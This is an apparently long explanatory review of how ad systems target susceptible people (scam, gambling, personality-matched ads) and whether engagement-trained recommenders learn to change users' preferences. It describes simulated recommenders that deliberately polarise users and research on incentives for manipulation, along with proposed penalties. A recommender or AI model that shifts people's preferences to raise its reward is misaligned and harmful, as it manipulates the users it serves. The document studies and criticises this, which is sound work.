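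*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handles this in its Lift tests. Meta randomly puts some users in a control group, and they go through the same ad auction as everyone else. If the ad being tested wins for a control user, the system removes it at the last moment and shows the runner-up. In 3,204 of these tests, the test and control groups matched closely on 86 features, including all 72 numbers in a user embedding that Meta uses to rank ads. The paper says this embedding generally captures features such as age and gender, though Meta may supply those facts directly.

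A Lift test measures a campaign's average effect, and an uplift model uses the same kind of data to estimate the effect on each person. The simplest version, called a T-learner, trains one purchase model on people who could see the ad and another on people who couldn't. For a new person, it runs both models and subtracts the second prediction from the first. An S-learner trains a single model with "saw the ad" as one of its inputs, then runs it twice, with that input on and then off.

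These estimates need a lot of data because the differences are small. With 1,000 people like Ann in each group, the measured uplift has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, larger than the true effect of one point. Random control groups also cost money, because the company withholds ads from people who might have responded.

The benefit of targeting people by predicted uplift can be large, though. *Denoised IPW-Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation in Randomized Experiments* (2025) analyses a sample of data from experiments by the advertising company Criteo. It estimates that showing ads to all 25,000 people in the test set would produce 260 extra website visits, while showing them only to the half with the highest predicted uplift would produce 236. The estimated effect on that half was therefore about ten times the effect on the other half.

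Several companies now use uplift models to decide who gets a discount, a message or a sales call. *CanniUplift* (2026) describes one for an online marketplace, where an incentive to buy from one seller may only take sales from another. In a week-long test in October 2025, the extra sales from marketing were 4.1% higher and marketing costs were 2.5% lower than with the model already in use. *VALOR* (2026) reports that a global cloud provider was already using a T-learner to choose which business customers its sales staff should approach, and tested a newer uplift model against it.

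*Stageboost* (2026) is closer to finding people who are easy to sway. It describes a system that chooses which messages to show shoppers, including messages meant to create urgency, by estimating how much each one increases the chance of a purchase. The researchers compared it with choosing messages at random. After a successful live experiment, the company put a smaller, faster version into production.

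These systems are designed to estimate susceptibility. For some ads, a click predictor ranks people in almost the same order, even though it isn't designed to.

### Why the rankings agree for scams

Nobody can click an ad they haven't seen, so for clicks the second term in the uplift formula is zero and the predicted click probability is the uplift. This is usually harmless, because a click on a shoe ad may not change what anyone buys. But with a scam, hardly anyone sends money to a fake investment scheme they have never come across, so people's chance of falling for it after seeing the ad is nearly the same as the ad's effect on them.

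A model that accurately predicts who will fall for a scam ranks people by their susceptibility to it, without a control group or any label for gullibility. Ordinary training produces this ranking, because each click on a scam ad raises that person's predicted click rate for similar ads.

Some people click a scam ad out of curiosity and close the page, so a click doesn't show that someone would fall for the scam. Predicted responses would match susceptibility more closely if the scammer asked the platform to optimise for sign-ups or payments, because the model would then learn from the people who went that far. Someone who doesn't see the ad still has a small chance of falling for the scam, because they may encounter it in a private message.

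For gambling ads, ranking people by how likely they are to click can give a very different order from ranking them by how much the ad changes their behavior. A regular gambler may be very likely to click a betting ad and place a bet, but might have bet that evening without seeing it. The ad could have more effect on someone who is trying to stop, even if that person is less likely to click.

### Meta's internal documents on scam ads

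In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta personalises ads to match people's interests. We would expect this from a click predictor that treats a click on a scam like any other click.

In one document, Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. According to another, these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. When the certainty was lower, it charged the suspected advertiser more to win an auction, a policy it called "penalty bids".

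Such a penalty should reduce the number of scam ads, but it could also concentrate the remaining ones on the people most likely to click. Suppose a scammer bids $2 per click against a rival ad worth 2 cents per showing. The scam ad wins for anyone with a predicted click rate above 1%. If the penalty halves the weight of the scammer's bid, the ad wins only for people above 2%, so it reaches fewer people, but those with the highest predicted click rates. Reuters doesn't give the formula for the penalty, so this example assumes it acts as a discount on the bid.

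Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called an internal estimate that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned ads "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Tests of penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. In the story, Stone does not address the point about personalisation.

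That point comes from a single sentence in a Reuters news story, paraphrasing documents that Reuters didn't publish with it. According to Gulf Times' reprint, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, the documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions. The story doesn't report how many more scam ads a clicker sees, or whether Meta's staff measured the effect or inferred it from how the system works. It also doesn't show that the extra ads lead to extra losses.

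*Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state filed its complaint on October 22. The state draws on the Reuters story and alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. The case could bring out data on who saw the ads.

### Who sees scams and clickbait

Outside researchers have tried to find out by collecting the ads people see. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues recruited 132 active participants in the United States, who each ran a browser extension for three months in 2021 and 2022. Human annotators sorted 32,587 of the ads into categories, four of which counted as problematic: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads that Facebook's rules appeared to prohibit, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. Participants disliked about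 49% of the deceptive ads they rated, compared with 29% of ordinary ones.

Problematic ads made up about 12% of the ads the average participant saw, but some people saw far more. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of all showings of deceptive ads, while 80% of ordinary ad showings were spread across 60 participants.

The share of ads that were problematic was about 5 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people. This was partly because advertisers more often included older people when targeting deceptive ads and clickbait. To isolate Facebook's role, Ali and colleagues looked at ads that advertisers had left open to all American adults, and the age gap remained. Among white men without a degree, for example, they estimated with a model that about 19% of these ads seen by younger men were problematic, compared with 27% of those seen by older men.

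Most of that gap came from clickbait and financial ads. For deceptive ads alone, the difference was 1.1 points and could have been chance. Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive ads when advertisers hadn't targeted anyone, but only 16 of the participants were Hispanic.

Facebook's delivery system therefore seems to have sent more problematic ads to older people, but it may not have learned that they were easier to fool. If other advertisers bid less to reach older people, a clickbait ad with a low bid will win more auctions for them even if everyone is equally likely to click. Ali and colleagues couldn't see bids, budgets or predicted click rates. The financial ads also included useful products such as savings accounts.

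### Who sees gambling ads

The European Union now requires large platforms to publish data on who their ads reach. *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women* (Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's public ad library to study 411 ads from betting companies licensed in Ireland. Only 22% of the ads targeted men alone, and none targeted women alone. Together, the ads reached men's accounts 12.7 million times and women's accounts 5.5 million times, counting an account once for each ad that reached it.

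The ads aimed at men account for some of the difference. The remaining ads, for which advertisers didn't choose a gender, still reached 11.0 million men's accounts, twice the number for women. However, the study recorded only gender and age targets, so it would have missed other targeting that favored men, such as ads aimed at football fans.

In Ireland, 1.3% of men aged 25 to 34 are high-risk gamblers, compared with 0.2% of women of that age, and the ads reached this age group most. The ads therefore went disproportionately to a group with more problem gamblers. But men also gamble more in general, and the study can't show whether the ads went more often to men with a gambling problem than to other men.

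Advertisers can also ask Facebook to find people who resemble their existing customers. In the American audit, as many as a quarter of the ads on sensitive subjects other than finance used these "lookalike" audiences. If a casino's best customers include many problem gamblers, a search for similar people may find more of them, even if nobody intends it.

### A betting company's models of its customers

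In Britain, a man with a gambling problem sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data between 2017 and 2019. According to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, one of the company's models predicted which customers who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them. The marketing team used it to find people who would be receptive if encouraged to do so. The team was therefore treating the likelihood that a customer would bet during matches as uplift, even though some of those customers would have started without any encouragement.

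Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the company kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer. Its models marked the man as "high-value", but its safety checks never stopped the marketing because he couldn't afford to lose enough money to trigger them. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might be those most at risk of harm. A model that predicts spending can therefore pick out vulnerable people without estimating how easily they are swayed.

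The High Court ruled for the man, finding that his addiction had impaired his consent. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in April and decided to send the case back. It held that consent doesn't depend on a person's state of mind, and that the judge wasn't entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send the man personalised marketing. His claim that the marketing made him gamble more, which is a claim about uplift, remains unresolved.

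### Compulsive use of social media

Some people are vulnerable to compulsive use of the platform itself. *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* compared a year of Facebook activity from 1,094 Italians, mostly students, with their answers to six questions about such use, including how often they had tried to cut down on social media without success.

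The predictions of the best model using only Facebook data had a correlation of 0.32 with people's scores, and page Likes alone did almost as well, at 0.31. Age, gender and education together reached only 0.08, so the model was using more than demographics. Many of the strongest individual signals were simple measures of activity, such as how many pages someone had liked.

The model was less reliable at identifying the most serious cases. Its AUC averaged 0.73 for people above a strict cut-off, but ranged from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.93 across ten test sets. Each set had about 110 people, and if scores follow a bell curve, only about two of them would be above the cut-off. With a looser cut-off, the AUC was 0.66.

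A recommender records much the same activity, so its user vectors could contain some of this information. But the survey covered only one point in time, and it can't show that compulsive users respond more strongly to any particular video or notification. A model that predicts watch time would predict high values for them simply because they have watched a lot.

### Ads matched to personality

In 2017, a team that included two researchers from the Facebook Likes study made the best-known attempt to show that personal traits make people easier to persuade. Their three experiments reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. Advertisers couldn't target people by personality, so the team targeted people whose Likes were associated with extraversion or openness and varied whether the ads matched those traits. Matching ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched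 or generic ones.

Dean Eckles and colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook chooses who sees each ad, so the ads may have reached different kinds of people. Suppose half of all users click 2% of ads and the other half click 1%, whatever the ad contains. If Facebook shows one ad equally to both halves, its click rate is 1.5%. If 80% of the people who see another ad are from the half that clicks more, its rate is 1.8%. The second ad looks 20% more effective even though no individual is more likely to click it.

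*Reply to Eckles et al* agreed that such algorithms could in general undermine field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to explain these results. This argument has some merit, because a keener overall audience for one ad can't alone explain why extraverts would respond better to one ad and introverts to the other. But Facebook could still have found a better audience for the matching ad within each group, and the experiments couldn't rule this out because they didn't randomly assign individuals to ads.

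Burtch and colleagues later measured how common this problem is, using 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign on Meta's platforms in 2025. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations on a feature such as age or one of the numbers in the user embedding. In the Lift tests, only 0.16% did. The imbalance disappeared when the versions had identical settings, such as budget, targeting and placement, but only three tests met the strictest conditions. Most of the researchers work for Meta, and its ad system has changed a great deal since 2017, so we can't use these figures to estimate the bias in the original experiments.

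This may not matter to an advertiser who only wants to know which ad will do best on that platform with the same settings. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), a summary of research on the same problem, advises such advertisers to keep using these tests. The problem matters a lot for the claim that matching an ad to someone's personality makes it more persuasive. A 50% increase in purchases can also mean few extra buyers. If one person in 10,000 normally buys, it adds one buyer for every 20,000 people.

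A platform may have little need for personality scores, because an ad ranker can learn directly from clicks and purchases which people respond to which ads.

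## Does training for engagement reward changing what users want?

In principle, a recommender can get more clicks by changing people's tastes as well as by predicting them better. If someone's tastes depend partly on what they see, and some tastes lead to more clicks than others, a feed that moves people towards those tastes will collect more clicks over time. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the engineers reward total clicks and use a training method that can find the feed with the highest total.

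### A ten-round example

Suppose a person opens an app ten times. A mixed feed suits their present tastes and gets an average of 0.5 clicks per visit, or 5 in total. Another feed pushes a kind of video they don't yet like. It averages only 0.3 clicks per visit for the first three visits, but by then the person has acquired the taste, and the feed averages 0.8 for the other seven. Its total is 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5 clicks.

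Myopic training favors the mixed feed because it scores 0.5 in the first round, while the push scores 0.3. The result is the same in every later round because the person's tastes never change. Long-horizon training favors the push because it scores 6.5 over the full horizon, while the mixed feed scores 5.

A horizon of six rounds is enough for the push to come out ahead. The two feeds tie after five rounds, at 2.5 clicks each. Many long-horizon methods discount the future, so later clicks count for less. In this example, the mixed feed comes out ahead again if each round counts for less than about 76% of the round before.

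The push earns more clicks only because the user's taste changes. With unchanged tastes, it would have earned 0.3 clicks in each of the ten rounds, for a total of 3, so the change accounts for the other 3.5. A click log can look identical when a recommender discovers a taste the user already had. A recommender that tries cookery videos on someone who already likes cooking may also lose a few clicks before it gains any, but it has learned about the person's taste without changing it.

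Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made an influential version of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that algorithms that maximise clicks make people more predictable by changing their preferences, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable than others.

A recommender could get more clicks from people whose tastes are more predictable. Suppose one person clicks 50% of videos on each of two topics, and another clicks 90% on one topic and 10% on the other. Both click half of an even mix of the two, but a recommender that knows the second person's taste can get 90% by showing only the topic they prefer. Predictability isn't enough by itself, though, because a person who never clicks anything is perfectly predictable but of no use to a system that maximises clicks.

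Russell thought this was already happening on social media and had contributed to the resurgence of fascism. That claim needs evidence from real users. The formal work addresses the narrower question of when training would reward such influence.

### Incentives in causal diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent a system's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their diagram of a recommender, the posts the system shows affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks.

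They say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if its reward depends on how its choices affect those opinions. The test is a thought experiment. Keep the posts that the best policy would show (a policy is a rule for choosing what to show next), but give the user the opinions that some other choice of posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the incentive exists. In symbols, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

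$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

where $U$ is the number of clicks, $X_d$ is the user's opinions after seeing the posts $d$, and $o$ is what the system observes before it chooses. In the ten-round example, the push earns 6.5 clicks with the taste it creates and 3 with the taste the mixed feed would have left, so the incentive exists.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows an incentive to change users' opinions exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through those opinions, to the reward. The diagram for a recommender rewarded for clicks has such a path.

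The proof shows that the diagram allows the incentive, meaning that some set of probabilities consistent with the diagram would create it. The real probabilities may not. Everitt and colleagues point out that the diagrams also can't compare the strength of different incentives. The arrows would be the same even if a year of recommendations changed only one click in a million.

They propose changing the reward. A separate model predicts which posts the user would click with their original opinions, and the recommender is rewarded for those predicted clicks instead of the real ones, so changing the user's opinions doesn't increase its reward. But the prediction has to exclude the influence of earlier posts, which affects much of an ordinary click log. This change also works poorly for people whose interests change for other reasons. Someone who takes up politics after talking with a friend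 would keep getting a feed based on an outdated model of their interests.

### Hidden incentives in myopic training

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that myopic training, a seemingly simpler solution in which future clicks don't count, can fail. In their terms, an incentive is present if influencing users would improve a system's performance. It is hidden if training doesn't lead the system towards that influence, and revealed if training would do so given enough data and capacity. The system may not pursue even a revealed incentive, because the strategy may be too hard to find or other gains may be larger.

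One test of this used a game in which a program plays against its own past, choosing each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A program that always cooperates scores 0 a round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. If training counts only the current round, the program should defect every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

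The researchers then added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Now the programs often cooperated. Each copy still learned from immediate rewards, but a copy that happened to cooperate was benefiting from its own earlier cooperation when selection took place. Large populations and frequent selection made cooperation more common.

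It could happen even without a population. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too optimized only the current round's reward. When a program mostly repeats its last action, it usually cooperates after cooperating, which scores 0, and defects after defecting, which scores −0.5, so it overestimates the immediate value of cooperating. A recommender that learns from its own logs faces a similar problem, because it may credit its latest recommendation of a topic with interest that weeks of earlier recommendations created.

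Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose task was to predict which kind of article each user would click. By design, showing an article at the top of the page increased the user's interest in similar ones, and users became less likely to return if the top article didn't interest them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. This additional change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. In most runs, a single type of user eventually dominated the platform. A recommender can also make its audience more predictable without changing anyone's interests, by driving away users who are hard to predict.

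The researchers tried rotating the learners among separate environments so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they compare versions of a recommender in live tests lasting weeks. Each version may have learned only to predict the next click, but the company keeps the one whose users are most active at the end of the test. Selection among a few versions is much weaker than selection in the experiments, so it would probably find only influence on users that is large or easy to produce.

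### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to look ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise the sum of rewards over many steps. The paper defines user tampering as a strategy of changing a user's preferences to increase that sum. A system exploits tampering if it makes any recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced in a world where recommendations can't affect preferences. This gives a clear standard for simulations, though nobody can run the comparison on a real platform.

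In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on research on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side strengthens people's preference for their own. They capped the chance of a click at 75%.

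They trained the recommender with Q-learning, this time counting future clicks. For roughly the first quarter of a session with left-wing users, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, and the users' responses revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which got few clicks but hardened the users' views. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed centrists, whose views it couldn't usefully change, articles that matched their existing preferences.

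The polarising strategy could produce more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong left user. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the 75% cap, the polarising strategy would get 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

Yet a much cruder policy did about as well as the trained one. It recommended at random for the first ten rounds, then used only whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on deliberate polarisation when a safer policy would have done almost as well. The result could equally mean that deliberate polarisation gains little, even in a simulation built to allow it. The comparison isn't perfect, because ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, which also polarise people.

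The researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best policy with enough training. That guarantee does not extend to a recommender with millions of users and items.

### Measuring and penalising preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for a company to detect this kind of influence before it releases a recommender, and a way to train the recommender to avoid it.

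They tested the idea on simulated users, each with a preference represented by a direction on a circle. At each step, the user saw a selection of items and picked one, usually close to their preference. Engagement was the dot product of the chosen item and the preference. The preference then moved a little, following an economic theory in which people adopt tastes that are convenient given what they expect to see in future. All users began near 130°. The researchers made choices less random around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences lay there.

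A real company can't see users' preferences, so the team trained a transformer to infer them from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The transformer estimated a user's next preference from what they had seen and chosen so far, and a fixed formula turned that estimate into a predicted choice. To predict choices well, the transformer had to learn how preferences change.

The trained model can then simulate an unreleased recommender. The model predicts a preference, draws a choice, adds the choice to the history and repeats. Its estimates were nearly as good as those of a method given the simulation's true rules, and they stayed reasonably accurate when the researchers used a somewhat wrong formula for choices.

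The team then had to decide which preference changes are bad. They listed a few "safe shifts" they were willing to trust, rather than defining harm, and treated large departures from them as suspicious. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the "natural shift", the change that would occur if the feed were random. To score a recommender, they took the items people chose under it and calculated how engaging those items would have been for the same people with their initial preferences, or with the preferences a random feed would have given them.

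| Training | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under a random feed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty produced 31% more engagement than myopic training. But what people ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Myopic training moved people in the same direction, though less strongly.

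The penalised systems learned to maximise the combined score, which weights the other three columns equally, so the long-horizon version's good score is unsurprising. The fall in engagement is more informative, since it was about 30% compared with unpenalised long-horizon training and left engagement below even the plain myopic system. A company that cares mainly about engagement would need a strong reason to accept that loss.

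These results come from training on the simulated users directly. When Carroll and colleagues trained on their learned model instead, as a company would have to, the penalised system still had a far higher combined score than the unpenalised one, 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised system's score, putting it at 7.17 instead of 3.36. But it ranked the systems correctly, so a company might be able to use such a model to find out which of two recommenders is worse, though not how bad either is.

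The researchers chose the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may lack this property. The table therefore doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real platform.

### Why a short horizon isn't always safer

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of the ten-round argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose a person can have either of two sets of preferences, and the system can switch the person from the first to the second but never back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy makes the switch.

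One of their examples is a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and every later showing earns 100 points. The system's total is back to zero after the second showing and positive from the third onward.

A short horizon can also reward bad influence. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes people trust the recommendations less. A system with a short horizon still shows it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes some incentives but adds others.

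The team also compared eight objectives that a designer might choose when preferences can change, and found a flaw in each. One is to always judge outcomes by a person's initial preferences. If Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it, a system that maximised his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

If a system is judged by the preferences people would have developed without it, as in the 2022 work on natural shifts, it can no longer aim to help anyone change for the better. A stricter rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. In some of the examples, including Bob's, this rule allows only doing nothing.

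### Long-horizon training at Pinterest and elsewhere

Facebook had already used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, and researchers at YouTube had tested it in recommenders. Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has published a detailed account of a simpler approach. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) argue that full reinforcement learning is still hard to deploy because it needs a lot of data, must choose among an enormous number of items, and relies on rewards that may not carry over from the home feed to search.

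Their system gives a recommendation credit for what the person does afterwards in the same session:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the person's $i$-th later action, such as a save or a download, and $\gamma$ is the discount. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a save at the next step and a download at the third, each worth 1, would give 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Pinterest calculates these totals from its logs and trains an ordinary model to predict them. When ranking Pins, the system adds these predictions to those for immediate actions.

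In live tests on Pinterest's home feed, rewards for later downloads and screenshots increased the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and the number of weekly active users by 0.1%. Pinterest now uses such rewards in its home feed, search, related Pins and notifications.

Pinterest's training comes closer to rewarding a change in people's interests. It represents each user's established interests as a set of embeddings, and counts a Pin as new if its cosine similarity to each of them is below 0.6. Training gives double weight to examples in which someone engages with a new Pin. In a live test, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Wang and colleagues see this as helping people explore. The figure can't show whether those people acquired new tastes or the system found tastes they already had.

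*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a related Pinterest system that learns to predict whether people will return to Pins they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on previously saved Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Advertising has longer-term targets too. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (2026) describes a short-video platform that bids for ads using predictions of whether a user will stay. Bidding this way may mostly select people who are likely to stay, without changing anyone.

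Pinterest's main reward stops at the end of the session, so training gives no direct credit for a taste that develops over months. Longer-term effects enter through the engineers' choice of rewards and weights. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that predicts whether people return, and tuned the weights to improve measures of retention without reducing immediate engagement. YouTube's user model, which predicts the next 24 hours of viewing, has a similarly limited horizon. Both horizons extend beyond the next click, but neither system is close to planning a person's tastes a year ahead.

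### Could a real recommender find the strategy?

A recommender that is rewarded for changing what users want may still be unable to do it. Preferences are difficult to change, and any one video probably has a tiny effect compared with the noise in users' behaviour. A recommender may gain far more by matching people's present tastes better, and training will tend to produce those gains first.

The usual reply is that the system only has to detect that more clicks tend to follow some items than others, which Pinterest's session reward measures. It doesn't need to understand preferences or make a plan. This is right about the mechanism but leaves open whether the effect is large enough to matter.

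Limited exploration is a more specific obstacle. In the ten-round example, the push leads to more clicks only after three rounds in a row. A system that tries it once and goes back to the mixed feed gets 0.3 clicks instead of 0.5, and so estimates that the push reduces clicks. If the new kind of video appears at random in 5% of rounds, only one person in 8,000 will get it in each of the first three rounds. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a recommender rarely shows someone a category and so gets little evidence about whether they would like it.

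Large platforms can partly overcome this through their size, since one in 8,000 is still 12,500 people out of 100 million. Tastes may also shift slightly with each showing, in which case even a single showing affects later clicks. But small effects are hard to detect. With the mixed feed, chance alone makes the number of clicks in ten rounds vary from person to person by about 1.6, so the system would need about 100,000 people who were shown the item at random to detect a gain of 0.01 clicks. That's feasible for a broad category of videos but not for every combination of video and type of person.

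*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who resist by deliberately ignoring some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under the paper's assumptions, recommendations eventually stop affecting these users' opinions directly. Ignoring recommendations protects only people who notice the drift and mind it, and they consume less content as a result.

### When the change is welcome

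People may be grateful to a recommender for introducing them to jazz, so not all influence is bad. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that whether influence is bad depends on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, and one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

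If a recommender taught that author to like mushrooms, the change would be welcome, but the penalty from 2022 could still count it as a suspicious departure. Ashton and Franklin criticise using a random feed as the standard of what is natural. They also think causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because the recommender causes both.

This is a good objection to any rule that treats change itself as the harm, but it is weaker against a remedy that only removes the reward for causing change. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences is different from one with an incentive to preserve them. The first leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

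Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people how an item might change them and request their consent, as film ratings warn about content. It could also show people its estimate of their preferences and let them correct it. They acknowledge that a system might bypass these safeguards by also changing people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what to prefer.

A more immediate difficulty is that clicks carry little information about meta-preferences. A guilty pleasure and a wholehearted one can produce the same log, so training only on engagement gives a system no basis for treating them differently, and a platform would have to ask users which is which.

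### A different push for each user

The argument so far would apply even to a recommender that showed everyone the same feed. A latent user model strengthens the incentive to change what users want, and can create that incentive where none existed.

Suppose that only half the users acquire the new taste in the ten-round example. The push then gets 6.5 clicks from each of those users and 3 from each of the others, an average of 4.75. The mixed feed gets 5, so training for clicks would not favor the push if the system had to treat everyone alike. If the user embedding reveals who will acquire the taste, the system can push only those users, show everyone else the mixed feed, and average 5.75 clicks.

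The embedding doesn't have to be very accurate. If the system sorts a fraction $a$ of each group correctly, its average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[6.5a + 5(1-a)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[5a + 3(1-a)\bigr] = 4 + 1.75a$$

This exceeds 5 when $a$ is above about 57%. For comparison, the personality predictions described earlier typically put about 60% of people in the correct half. The relevant trait here is susceptibility to a particular push, and no one has to name it or look for it. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) make the related point that an AI system that learns what people value also learns where they are irrational, and can exploit that.

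Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows the same thing on a small scale. Its recommender pushed left-wing and right-wing users in opposite directions, using only counts of the articles each user had seen and clicked from each source. It needed about a quarter of the session to identify the type of user. A platform that stores an embedding based on thousands of past views has much of that information before the session starts.

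Such a count can also miss the reason for a click. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob click the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. A push towards national politics would work better on Alice, but the recommender can't tell the two apart by their clicks. A record that also included searches and viewing times might distinguish them.

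Platforms could use the same information to protect people. Everitt and colleagues' remedy requires predicting what a person would have clicked with their original opinions, and the penalty from 2022 requires estimating how that person's preferences are changing. A company that already computes a detailed embedding for every user has much of the information needed for both. The rewards that Wang and colleagues describe at Pinterest include a penalty for Pins that people open and quickly abandon, but none for changing what people want.

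## Do deployed recommenders change users' preferences?

Field experiments show that recommenders change what people see and click, and a few of the experiments have found small changes in political attitudes after weeks or months. No experiment has shown that a recommender learned to cause these changes in attitudes because they increase engagement.

Four outcomes are easy to confuse: what people see, what they click, what they say they want, and the attitudes they still hold away from the feed. If a site doubles the share of cookery videos in its feed, people will probably watch more of them even if they like cookery no more than before. Changes in clicks are therefore poor evidence of changes in preferences, and the most useful experiments also include surveys outside the feed.

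### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from a list of four recommendations. The researchers took these from YouTube's real recommendations but changed the mix of viewpoints. A balanced list had two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted list had three that agreed with the video the person had just watched and one that didn't.

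With the slanted lists, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced lists, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. People picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the slanted lists contained more videos from one side, so viewing could have changed without any change in taste.

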